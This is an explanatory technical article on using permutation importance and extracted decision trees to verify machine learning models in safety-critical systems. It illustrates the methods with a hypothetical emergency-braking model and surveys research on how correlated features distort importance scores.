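# Permutation importance and extracted decision trees as tools for verifying machine learning systems in safety-critical domains

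## What verifying a learned model involves, and what the two tools offer

Permutation importance and extracted decision trees are two methods for examining a trained machine learning model without needing access to its parameters. These are the many numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Permutation importance measures how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles the values of one input. An extracted decision tree is a small, readable model that imitates the larger one. Both methods interest engineers who must decide whether a learned model is fit for a car, an aircraft or a hospital ward, where its errors can injure people.

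### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the requirements and the system fit the real purpose and setting. To verify a product under NASA's systems engineering guidance, engineers must show by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that it complies with each "shall" statement in its specification. Validation uses the same four methods, but under realistic conditions and with typical users in mind, and NASA advises engineers to keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

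A system can pass verification and fail validation, as a small invented example shows. A car's emergency braking model outputs either "brake" or "do not brake". It has four features, or input variables: the range to the obstacle ahead as measured by radar, the same range as measured by lidar (which uses laser light), the closing speed, and an ice flag that is 1 on an icy road and 0 otherwise. Its one requirement is that it shall brake whenever the true range divided by the closing speed is under 2 seconds. Both sensors report the true range with a small error when they work properly.

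Engineers call this ratio the time to collision. UN Regulation 131 also defines it as distance divided by relative speed at an instant. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a distance of 30 metres gives a ratio of 1.5 seconds, so the model must brake. A distance of 50 metres gives 2.5 seconds, so the requirement does not apply.

Verifying the model means showing that it brakes for every combination of inputs with a ratio below 2. Validating the requirement means finding out whether 2 seconds is enough. A car closing at speed v and braking at a constant rate a uses up a distance of v²/2a before the closing speed reaches zero. At a time to collision of 2 seconds, it has a distance of 2v available, so it avoids the obstacle only if v is at most 4a. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment to the UN braking rules that defines emergency braking as a demand of at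 least 5 m/s². At that rate, with no delay, the 2-second rule works up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², it works up to 4 metres per second, which is less than 15 km/h. The requirement does not depend on the ice flag, so a model could satisfy it fully and the car could still hit obstacles on ice.

The requirement also allows needless braking, since a model that brakes all the time meets it. Needless braking concerns regulators. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 release, the US road safety agency NHTSA asks for data on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking. A real specification would need a second requirement to limit needless braking.

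### Why learned models are hard to verify

If a programmer had written the braking function by hand, one line of code would divide range by speed and compare the result with 2. A reviewer could point to that line and to the requirement it implements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) explains that aviation software standards require this link in both directions, so every line of code must have a requirement that justifies it. A neural network that learned braking from recorded drives lacks this link, because it consists of arithmetic on weights and no single weight corresponds to the 2-second rule. The reviewer cannot show by tracing that the network implements the whole requirement, and cannot rule out that training added behaviour nobody asked for.

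The requirement is often incomplete. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe in words every way a runway may look in every weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and hope that the images supply what the written specification lacks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the broader point that safety requirements for learned systems are rarely complete and formal at the start. Engineers have to gather them from regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and expert knowledge, so the braking example, whose requirement fits in one line, is unusual.

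Without traceability, engineers fall back on testing, and the usual test result is an average. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the model answers input x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and P(x) is the probability that x comes up in use. An input that rarely comes up adds almost nothing to the sum, however bad the consequences of getting it wrong. Because the sum depends on P, a braking model's failure probability changes when the model is moved from Portugal to Finland, even though its parameters stay the same. Test accuracy therefore means little unless the test cases resemble the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

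In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show that an average can obscure performance in rare conditions. They ran an object detector on a large set of driving images, and it found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in them, a share of 0.65. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. Missing all 22 would have lowered the overall share only from 0.6532 to 0.6530. Twenty-two cases are also too few to measure precisely how badly the detector performs in fog, so the test gives the engineer little more than grounds for suspicion.

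Learned models also fail differently from worn-out hardware. Pai notes that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so if it gets an input wrong once, it will get it wrong every time. A fault in the braking model is best pictured as a region in the space of inputs, and the fault affects every car that runs the model and receives an input in that region.

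Showing that failures are rare by testing alone can take a very large number of trials. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. Pai's example is a learned component that watches for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the crew gets a warning. The safety assessment allows at most 2 failures in 10,000 flights. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take roughly 15,000 flights without a miss, even though the assessment rates the failure as minor. If the developers retrain the model, they have to start the count again.

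The numbers are far worse for road vehicles. Liu and Feng estimate in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that evaluating a self-driving car requires hundreds of millions of miles of testing, because dangerous situations are so rare in ordinary traffic. Testers can save time by constructing dangerous scenarios, but according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), such shortcuts typically need detailed operating data, validated simulators or fully specified prior assumptions.

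McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that there is no widely agreed best way to verify and validate machine learning. They doubt that verification and validation will ever be as rigorous for machine learning as they usually are for conventional software, and think that methods for explaining models may therefore take on a larger role.

### How a decision tree classifies an input

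A decision tree is a model that a person can read. It classifies an input by a series of tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, for example "is the lidar range at most 40 metres?" Each answer leads down one of two branches, either to another test or to a leaf, an end point that holds the output. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any route from the top to a leaf. A perfectly balanced tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*). A depth of 3 gives 8 leaves, which fit on a page. A depth of 10 gives 1,024, and a depth of 20 gives more than a million.

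Each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of inputs. For example, the route to a leaf marked "brake" might have two tests, "lidar range at most 40 metres" and "closing speed above 20 metres per second". Each test limits one feature, and the inputs that reach the leaf are exactly those within both limits. On a plot of range against speed, these inputs fill a rectangle. The route does not test radar range or the ice flag, so those may take any value. With all four features, the rectangle becomes a four-dimensional box. Since every test sends each input down exactly one branch, the boxes of all the leaves cover the whole space without overlapping.

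This geometry makes a tree easy to check against a requirement. Suppose that a leaf marked "do not brake" covers lidar ranges above 60 metres and closing speeds of at most 25 metres per second, and that the lidar reading is exact. The most dangerous corner of the box combines the shortest range with the highest speed, and the ratio there is 60/25, or 2.4 seconds. The ratio is larger everywhere else in the box, so this one division shows that no input reaching the leaf can break the 2-second rule. If the leaf allowed speeds up to 35 metres per second, the ratio at the corner would be about 1.7 seconds, and the engineer would have found a concrete violation, because the tree would fail to brake at 61 metres and 35 metres per second.

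Boxes also fit diagonal boundaries poorly. The line on which range equals twice the closing speed is diagonal, but the sides of the boxes are parallel to the axes, so a tree can only approximate the line with a staircase, and finer steps take more leaves. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani favour tree-based models for safety-critical work because their simple structure suits systematic analysis, but they think a single tree may not be enough for non-trivial problems. They turn to ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, but the number of combinations to check can then explode. Developers therefore have reasons to deploy a model that is not a readable tree, which raises the question of what an engineer can learn about it afterwards.

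### The two tools

Permutation importance assigns one number to each feature of a trained model. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes the method as randomly shuffling one feature's values and measuring how much the model's score drops. Shuffling breaks the connection between the feature and the right answer. If the braking model's error rises sharply when closing speed is shuffled, the model was relying on closing speed. If shuffling the ice flag changes nothing, the model did not need the flag on those test cases. The procedure needs only inputs, correct answers and the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model. *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) chose it partly for that reason, since it applies equally to tree ensembles and deep neural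 networks. For the braking model, the result is four numbers, which don't show the speed at which it starts to brake.

An extracted decision tree contains thresholds. The engineer feeds many inputs to the original model, records its outputs, and trains a decision tree to reproduce them. The tree therefore learns the model's mistakes too, whereas an ordinary tree would learn the correct answers. *Single Tree Approximation*, an entry in an online handbook, names Trepan as one of the first methods to do this for neural networks, and notes that each path from the top of the tree to a leaf explains the decision at that leaf. The path explains only the tree's output, and the original model may reach the same output in another way or produce a different one. The tree's usefulness to a verifier depends on its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree.

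Both tools describe a whole model, unlike many other explanation methods. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from an assurance programme at the University of York, distinguishes local methods, which explain an individual decision, from global ones, which describe the model's overall logic. After a crash, an investigator wants to know why the car failed to brake at that junction. LIME, a popular local method, would answer by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to the one from the crash. Before deployment, there is no such input to start from. A requirement that begins with "whenever" covers all inputs, but local explanations cover only the cases somebody thought to ask about. McDermid and colleagues likewise pair a regulator's approval of a system with global explanation of the model.

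Describing a whole model means losing detail. Permutation importance is an average over test cases, like the accuracy figures it is supposed to supplement, and a small tree must leave out much of what a large network does.

### Three uses to test

An engineer might hope to use the tools to find faults, to confirm that a model relies on the right inputs, and to prove that it meets a requirement. These goals require quite different strengths of evidence.

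Of the verification tasks, finding faults requires the least accuracy from the tools. Suppose the extracted tree has a leaf marked "do not brake" at short range and high speed. The engineer runs an input from that region through the original model. If the model fails to brake, the fault is real, even if the tree imitates the model poorly elsewhere. If it brakes, the test has found no fault but has taken only a few minutes.

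Confirming that a model relies on the right inputs is harder, because it means trusting a reassuring result. Accuracy doesn't show which inputs a model relies on. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether intensive-care patients are ready to come off a ventilator, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. They used DeepLIFT, an importance method that works differently from permutation, and found that the slightly more accurate network gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and was more consistent with clinical knowledge. For the braking model, the engineer would like to see high importance for range and closing speed, and would have to decide what a low score for radar range means when lidar supplies nearly the same number.

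Proof is the most ambitious use. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani want guarantees that there are no misclassifications, or at least a clear signal when nobody can give such a guarantee. The box-by-box check can provide this for a tree, but the car runs the original model. If the two disagree on even 1% of inputs, the dangerous inputs may be among them, so applying the proof to the original model requires a further argument. A proof about the original model would also have limits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that all such verification needs strong assumptions, and that a component that meets its specification can still contribute to a failure through its interaction with other components, which in this car include two range sensors and the brakes.

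## Computing permutation importance and comparing it with engineering knowledge

Besides the original model and test cases with correct answers, permutation importance needs a loss function, which assigns a number to each output according to how wrong it is. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers. The procedure has five steps:

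1. Run the model on the test cases and record the average loss, E₀. This is the baseline error.
2. Choose a feature j and shuffle its values across the test cases. Leave the other features and the correct answers in place.
3. Run the model on the shuffled cases and record the average loss, Eⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles and take the mean of Eⱼ.
5. Do the same for every other feature and sort the features by score.

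The score is either a difference or a ratio:

Importance of j = mean(Eⱼ) − E₀, or mean(Eⱼ) / E₀

A difference of 0, or a ratio of 1, means the model did no worse without the feature's information. Shuffling keeps the feature's values, and so its range and average, but assigns them to cases at random. The model stays fixed, so the score describes this model and may not apply to another trained on the same data.

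### From random forests to any model

Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) for a single type of model, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training cases. For each tree, Breiman shuffled a feature's values among the cases left out of its sample, ran those cases through the tree and collected the votes. The feature's score was the percentage increase in wrong answers. The method needed no separate test set because it used the left-out cases.

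Breiman tested permutation importance on the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, using a random forest that predicted each member's party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. The ranking was less helpful on diabetes data. Variable 8 ranked second, after variable 2, but adding it to a forest that already used variable 2 lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carry some of the same information.

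Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the method to any model that an engineer can query. They shuffle the inputs to the whole model, where Breiman shuffled the inputs to each tree. They also replace the random shuffle with a complete calculation, in which every case takes the feature's value from every other case in turn:

E(switched) = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xⱼ, zᵢ))

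Here n is the number of test cases, f is the model and L is the loss. Case i keeps its correct answer yᵢ and its other features zᵢ, but takes the value xⱼ from case j. With 10,000 test cases, this sum needs almost 100 million model runs for each feature. Fisher and colleagues therefore give a second version that needs fewer runs, which splits the cases into two halves and swaps the feature between them.

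### A table worked by hand

In the earlier emergency braking example, the correct answer is "brake" when the time to collision is under 2 seconds and "do not brake" otherwise. The model actually brakes when the lidar range divided by the closing speed is under 1.8 seconds, and it ignores radar range and the ice flag. The engineer cannot see this rule but has six test cases. The last two columns show one random shuffle of closing speed.

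| Case | Lidar range (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Time to collision (s) | Correct answer | Model's output | Shuffled speed (m/s) | Output after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | no brake | no brake | 20 | brake (wrong) |
| 2 | 21 | 15 | 1.4 | brake | brake | 10 | no brake (wrong) |
| 3 | 38 | 20 | 1.9 | brake | no brake (wrong) | 30 | brake |
| 4 | 60 | 25 | 2.4 | no brake | no brake | 15 | no brake |
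| 5 | 48 | 30 | 1.6 | brake | brake | 35 | brake |
| 6 | 84 | 35 | 2.4 | no brake | no brake | 25 | no brake |

The baseline error is 1/6 and the error after shuffling is 2/6, so the importance of closing speed is 1/6 as a difference and 2 as a ratio. Case 3 went from wrong to right because its new speed happened to be higher.

With so few cases, the result depends heavily on which of the 720 possible orders of the six speeds the shuffle produces. If it had produced 20, 10, 15, 35, 25 and 30, five of the six answers would have been wrong. The complete calculation removes this element of chance by combining each case with every other case's speed. The model gets 12 of these 30 combinations wrong, an error of 0.40. The importance of closing speed is then 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23, or 2.4 as a ratio. The same calculation for lidar range gives 18 wrong answers out of 30 and an importance of 0.43. Radar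 range and the ice flag have an importance of exactly 0.

Ordinary shuffling gives lower scores on average than the complete calculation, because a shuffle sometimes leaves a case with its own value. With n cases, the average score is (n − 1)/n times the score from the complete calculation. This lowers the score by about 17% for six cases, but by only 0.1% for 1,000 cases.

### Choosing the loss, the data and the number of shuffles

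The difference and the ratio always put the features in the same order, but the difference is more practical for safety work. The ratio is undefined when the model makes no errors on the test cases, which is the result its developers want. The difference is also easy to interpret, because a score of 0.23 means 23 additional wrong decisions per 100 cases.

The loss function should reflect which errors are dangerous. Counting wrong answers treats a missed obstacle and a needless stop as equally bad. Of the 12 wrong answers in the example, 7 were missed obstacles and 5 were needless stops, and an engineer can compute a separate score for each. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a software manual, Breiman and Cutler stopped using the share of wrong answers as the measure in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability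 the model gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. The margin can show a loss of confidence even if the answer stays the same, but it requires a model that outputs probabilities. The choice of measure can also change how features rank. *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an earlier study of customers leaving a company, in which two performance criteria led to overlapping sets of top features in different orders.

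Permutation importance can be computed on training data, which shows what the model has learned to use, including accidental patterns, or on test data, which shows what helps it on new cases. Dankers, in *PFI*, compared the two on simulated data with four independent features. For a well-tuned model, the ratios ran from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. For an overfitted model, which had learned accidental patterns in its training data, the training scores spread much more widely, while the test scores hardly changed. Coadou (2022), in *Boosted decision trees*, suggests that a feature that matters on training data but not on held-out data may be a source of overfitting. A verifier should report the test scores, on cases that resemble the operating domain, and can use the training scores as a diagnostic.

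Engineers usually repeat the shuffle and average the results. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), who run permutation importance daily on recommendation models at Pinterest, question whether this is the best use of computing time. They show that a single shuffle is already right on average for a given test set. Averaging R shuffles reduces the variance caused by shuffling by a factor of R, but the same computing time could go into more test cases. For a braking model with a few thousand recorded near-collisions and no prospect of more, repeats take little computing time and are worth doing.

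An engineer can also shuffle related features as a group. For the two range sensors, this means moving each pair of radar and lidar readings intact from one case to another. The score then measures how much the model relies on range from either source. Arun and colleagues used group scores to find features that a search model could do without. They proposed removing sets of 32, 48 and 59 features, and all three removals looked harmless in offline tests, even after retraining. In live tests, the model without the largest set failed the company's checks. A low group score on stored data is therefore weak evidence that a feature can be removed, even if a retrained model also does well offline.

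### Putting an interval around the score

Repeated shuffles give a spread of scores, which people often draw as an error bar. In the teaching slides *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the bars run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the repeats. These bars show only the variation due to shuffling. They don't show the uncertainty from having only six test cases, which would remain even if an engineer ran all 720 orders of the six speeds.

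An interval for a fixed model also has to account for the choice of test cases. The engineer can subtract each case's original loss from its average loss after shuffling and treat the differences as a sample. For closing speed, the six differences are 0.8, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Their mean is 0.23 and their standard deviation is 0.53, which gives a rough 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.79. The engineer therefore can't even establish from six cases that the model uses closing speed. If the standard deviation stayed the same, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the mean would take about 430 cases.

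Retraining the model adds another source of uncertainty, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learning algorithm. To test importance to the algorithm, they describe training a new model on each of several repeated splits of the data and applying a corrected t-test to the results. They cite one recommendation of 10 to 15 rounds and another of 25. According to *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), the correction improves the variance estimate but rests on strong assumptions that often fail in practice. For approval of one frozen model, the relevant interval is the one for the fitted model.

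Testing many features creates false alarms. If an engineer runs independent tests on 22 irrelevant features at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears important is about 68%. Burk and colleagues advise controlling the chance of even one false positive when the purpose is to confirm a claim. A safety argument often needs to show the opposite, that the model does not rely on some feature, and a non-significant score does not establish this. The upper end of the interval for that feature's importance has to fall below a limit that the engineers set in advance.

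### Writing down the expected ranking first

Permutation importance scores can be used to check a model only if there are expectations to compare them with. Engineers should write these down before anyone computes the scores, because people easily find reasons for a ranking they have already seen. The record should state which features ought to matter, which ought to score near zero, which loss and test cases apply, and what the team will do if the scores don't match expectations.

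Permutation importance scores depend on how much each feature varies in the test cases, so intuition is a poor guide to their order. If a requirement has a formula, the engineers can calculate the expected scores by shuffling the formula's inputs. For the six cases, shuffling the inputs to the 2-second rule gives an importance of 0.63 for range and 0.37 for closing speed. The expected ranking is therefore range, closing speed, and then the ice flag, with a score of zero.

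The model passes this check for lidar range, closing speed and the ice flag even though it brakes too late to meet the requirement, because a threshold can be wrong without changing the order of the features.

If the engineers expected the model to use both sensors, they should investigate why radar range scored zero. A feature can score low because another feature supplies the same information, so the engineer next queries the model directly. The engineer sets the radar range to 30 metres, the lidar range to 100 metres and the closing speed to 20 metres per second, as if the lidar had failed to detect a nearby car. The model does not brake. The importance score did not prove a fault, but it prompted a test which showed that a single faulty lidar reading can disable the braking.

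To judge small scores, developers add a column of random numbers to the inputs before training. Any real feature that scores no higher than this noise has no demonstrated importance. Some other importance measures can give noise high scores. The *rfVarImpOOB vignette*, documentation for a statistics package, shows this with data on Titanic passengers. It uses Gini importance, which adds up how much each feature helps a forest to separate the classes in its training data. Passenger ID ranked third in a model that also used age, sex and ticket class, and it still ranked third after the ID numbers were shuffled.

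The noise column has to be present during training, because a model trained without it has no input for it. An engineer who receives such a model must either ask the developers for a version trained with the noise column or find an existing input that cannot matter, such as the serial number of a recording.

### Permutation importance in an Airbus validation pipeline

*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid, sets out ten steps for validating a learned model, of which permutation importance is the eighth. The first three cover the data, the split into training and test sets, and the training. The next four examine the errors, first overall and then by region of the inputs and outputs. The last two improve the model and attach an uncertainty to its predictions.

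The example is a neural network that replaces slow structural calculations. It receives the loads on a part of the fuselage and details of the manoeuvre, and predicts six reserve factors, one for each way the structure might fail. A reserve factor of 0 means an extreme risk of failure and 5 an extremely low one. On about a million test cases, the predictions for one type of failure had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. In rare cases, however, the errors were extreme, and some of these dangerously underestimated the risk.

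In the paper's illustration of the eighth step, 3 of 22 features matter clearly more than the rest. The ranking has two uses in the pipeline. First, an expert should be able to understand and justify the top features. This is a weaker check than comparing the result with a ranking fixed in advance, because the expert sees the answer before explaining it. Second, the ranking narrows the search for regions with large errors. With 22 features, an engineer could examine more than four million combinations, and can use the scores to decide where to begin. This use is sound even if the ranking is imperfect, because a poor starting point only makes the search longer.

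Lacasa and colleagues measure importance by the mean squared error, which gives an error at a reserve factor of 4.5 the same weight as an equal error at 0.5. They suggest training with relative errors so that cases close to failure count for more. Using relative errors for the importance scores as well would show which features the network relies on near failure.

### Whether shuffling can lower the error

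Shuffling a feature can lower the error, although Lacasa and colleagues state that the error after shuffling is always at least as large as the baseline for any feature. In the six braking cases, if the shuffled speeds come out as 15, 20, 25, 10, 35 and 30, the model gets every case right and the error falls from 1/6 to 0. *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar's 2022 thesis, illustrates the method with a small table in which the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.478 after shuffling, although this is the loss for a single case, not the average.

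The statement often fails for a noise feature. If a model has learned to use a column of random numbers, the column's original order in the test data is as arbitrary as any shuffled order, so one shuffle is as likely to lower the error as to raise it.

More test cases will not always make the statement hold. A model that brakes only when a warning flag is 0, although it should brake only when the flag is 1, is always wrong. If the flag is 1 in half of the cases, shuffling its values makes the model right about half the time, so its error drops from 1 to about 0.5. Fisher and colleagues describe the same possibility for a model that treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated when the correlation is negative.

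The statement does hold on average over unlimited test cases if the model is the best possible predictor. Shuffling removes information, and no prediction with less information can beat the best prediction with all of it. The Airbus network, with its million test cases and close fit, probably comes near enough to this ideal for its leading features. A verifier should not assume that other models do. A small negative score is usually due to chance, but one that persists over many shuffles and a large test set suggests that the model uses the feature in the wrong direction, perhaps because of a reversed sign or a change in how a sensor encodes its readings.

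### Combining several importance measures

Importance measures often disagree, and one response is to combine them. In *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo tested this on artificial data for which they knew the true importance of every feature. Their 45 datasets had 20, 60 or 100 features, of which between 20% and 100% were informative, and one of three levels of noise. They ran each experiment ten times.

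They trained random forests, gradient boosted trees, support vector machines and deep neural networks, and applied permutation importance and SHAP to each. SHAP divides an output among the features by averaging the effect of adding each feature to combinations of the others. For the neural networks, they also used integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a neutral input to the real one. They then combined the scores in several ways. One of these, called majority vote, averages each feature's scores from the methods that gave it its most common rank.

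Overall, the combined scores had 15% less error than the scores from single methods. The gain depended heavily on how many features were informative, as these average errors show:

| Informative features | Permutation importance | SHAP | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 60% | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.127 |

When only 20% of the features mattered, majority vote was worse than either method alone, while a simple average of the scores had an error of 0.021. The average might therefore be a safer choice in the Airbus example, where 3 of 22 features dominate.

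The combined score has a bigger drawback for a verifier because it mixes four types of model. It estimates which features matter in the data, but the verifier needs to know which features matter to the one model that will control the car. If a neural network relied on the ice flag and the other three models did not, combining the scores would hide this. Comparing several measures is still useful when an engineer applies them to the same model. Of the three measures, only integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. When the methods all disagree, Rengasamy and colleagues advise that the safest option is to investigate why.

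## When permutation importance misleads a verifier

An engineer can compute permutation importance correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it, most often because features are correlated. A rare hazard or the existence of other, equally accurate models can mislead just as badly.

### Shuffling creates inputs that never occur

Shuffling one feature breaks its correlation with the other features. In the braking example, radar and lidar report the same range to within a small error. If the ranges in the test cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres, shuffling the radar column makes the two sensors disagree by more than 5 metres in about 90% of cases. The training data probably contain no such disagreements, so the model has to extrapolate, and the importance score mostly reflects how it does so. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives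 the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data for which they knew the correct feature ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent, except that in some runs the first two, both with a weight of 1, had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 cases and averaged the feature ranks over repeated runs.

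When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their weights for all three models. When the first two features were correlated, it ranked them above the other three with the same weight for the forest and the network, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking did not change. In a variant where the correlated features had weights of 0.8, larger samples removed the error if the correlation was weak, but strongly correlated features still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

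To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues trained forests on two correlated features, of which only the first affected the outcome. The forests' predictions depended on the first feature alone near the training data, but on both features elsewhere. A tree returns the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf that an input reaches. If the first feature is low and the second is high, no training case is similar, and the leaf may contain cases where both are low or cases where both are high. Shuffling the second feature creates such inputs and changes the predictions, so an irrelevant feature appears important. Neural networks extrapolated less consistently. The predictions of 100 networks varied much more away from the data than near it, so part of a network's importance score can be due to chance in training.

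In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) had already traced part of the problem to the way forests grow. They simulated twelve features. Features 1 to 4 were correlated at 0.9 and had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Features 5 to 8 were independent and had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so a measure that reflects the size of the weights would score both sets alike. Over 500 runs, permutation importance greatly overestimated the correlated set. Feature 4 had no effect on the outcome, but the forests often used it as a substitute for features 1 and 2, because it was correlated with them and each split can choose only from a random selection of features. Its high score therefore misrepresented its effect on the outcome but partly reflected how much the forests used it.

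Hooker and colleagues advise against ordinary shuffling, but their aim is to learn about the relationship in the data. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the model as fixed. A verifier is conducting an audit, so the model's response to strange inputs matters if those inputs can reach it. Healthy sensors never disagree by 50 metres, but they can when one fails. Suppose instead that the car's software computed the time to collision from the lidar range and speed and gave it to the model as a fifth feature. No sensor fault could make this number inconsistent with the other two, so a score from shuffling it alone would describe inputs that the model never receives.

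A table of correlations can miss the dependence between features that makes permutation importance misleading. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, used the sine and cosine of a random angle as two features. These have zero correlation, but each almost determines the other, and shuffling inflated both importance scores. Their test adds a column of random numbers before training, then shuffles each feature in turn and measures how far the shuffled cases are from the training cases in the same leaves. If the distances for a feature are larger than those for the random column, its score depends on extrapolation. The test flagged two features with a correlation of 0.75, with p-values of about 0.0001, and did not flag independent ones.

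Foote and Krizanc also show that a ranking can fail badly. In one simulation, six of the eight features belonged to two correlated groups and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while a conditional measure ranked them first. Their test needs access to the leaves of a forest and weakens with more features. An engineer who can only query the model can still measure the distance from each shuffled case to the nearest real one.

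### Two sensors with the same information

A linear model makes the effect of redundancy easy to calculate. Suppose the car estimates the range to an obstacle as a weighted sum of the lidar and radar readings, and the loss is the squared error. Shuffling replaces a reading x with a reading x′ from another case, which changes the output by β(x′ − x), where β is the feature's weight. The average squared difference between two unrelated readings is twice their variance. If the model's original errors are uncorrelated with the reading, the increase in loss is:

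Importance = 2β²Var(x)

If both readings have a variance of 1, of which 0.001 is independent sensor error, their correlation is 0.999. Conditional importance redraws a reading only from values that are plausible given the other sensor. It therefore replaces Var(x) with the variance of x given the other reading, which is about 0.002 here. The table compares three models.

| Weights (lidar, radar) | Permutation importance (lidar, radar) | Conditional importance (lidar, radar) | Both shuffled together |
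|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.004, 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001, 0.001 | 2 |
| 2, −1 | 8, 2 | 0.016, 0.004 | 2 |

All three models predict well, with a mean squared error of at most 0.005, or 0.5% of the variance in range. They respond differently to a faulty sensor, and permutation importance reflects this. The first model fails if the lidar fails and is unaffected if the radar fails. The second halves the error of either sensor. The third doubles a lidar error of 1 metre, and it underestimates the range by 1 metre if the radar reads 1 metre too long.

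Conditional importance is near zero for both sensors in all three models because, while both sensors work, neither adds much to what the other supplies. It does not measure how much a model relies on a sensor. An engineer who took the near-zero values as evidence that a model does not rely on lidar would be wrong about every model in the table.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) criticizes permutation importance because a feature's score does not necessarily fall as the feature becomes nearly identical to another. This is a drawback when deciding which features to collect but an advantage when studying sensor failures, because a lidar that duplicates the radar can still fail on its own. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* likewise concludes that the application determines whether the higher scores of correlated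 features count as bias.

*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* notes that redundancy can also lower scores if different combinations of features lead to the same prediction. Suppose a car has three range sensors and uses the median reading. Shuffling one sensor's readings hardly changes the median, because the other two sensors still agree. All three sensors therefore score close to zero, although the model depends entirely on range. If every feature that measures some quantity scores near zero, the engineer should shuffle them together before concluding that the model doesn't use that quantity.

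### Computing conditional importance

A conditional importance score depends on how well the engineer can estimate which values are plausible. Fisher and colleagues describe two approaches. If the other features take only a few distinct values, the engineer can shuffle within groups of cases that match on all of them. Otherwise, the engineer can predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors between cases and add them back to the predictions. For the lidar, this means predicting its reading from the radar and shuffling only the small prediction errors. The second approach assumes that the size and pattern of these errors do not depend on the other features. If the errors grow in heavy rain, for example, shuffling would give some dry-weather cases errors that only occur in rain.

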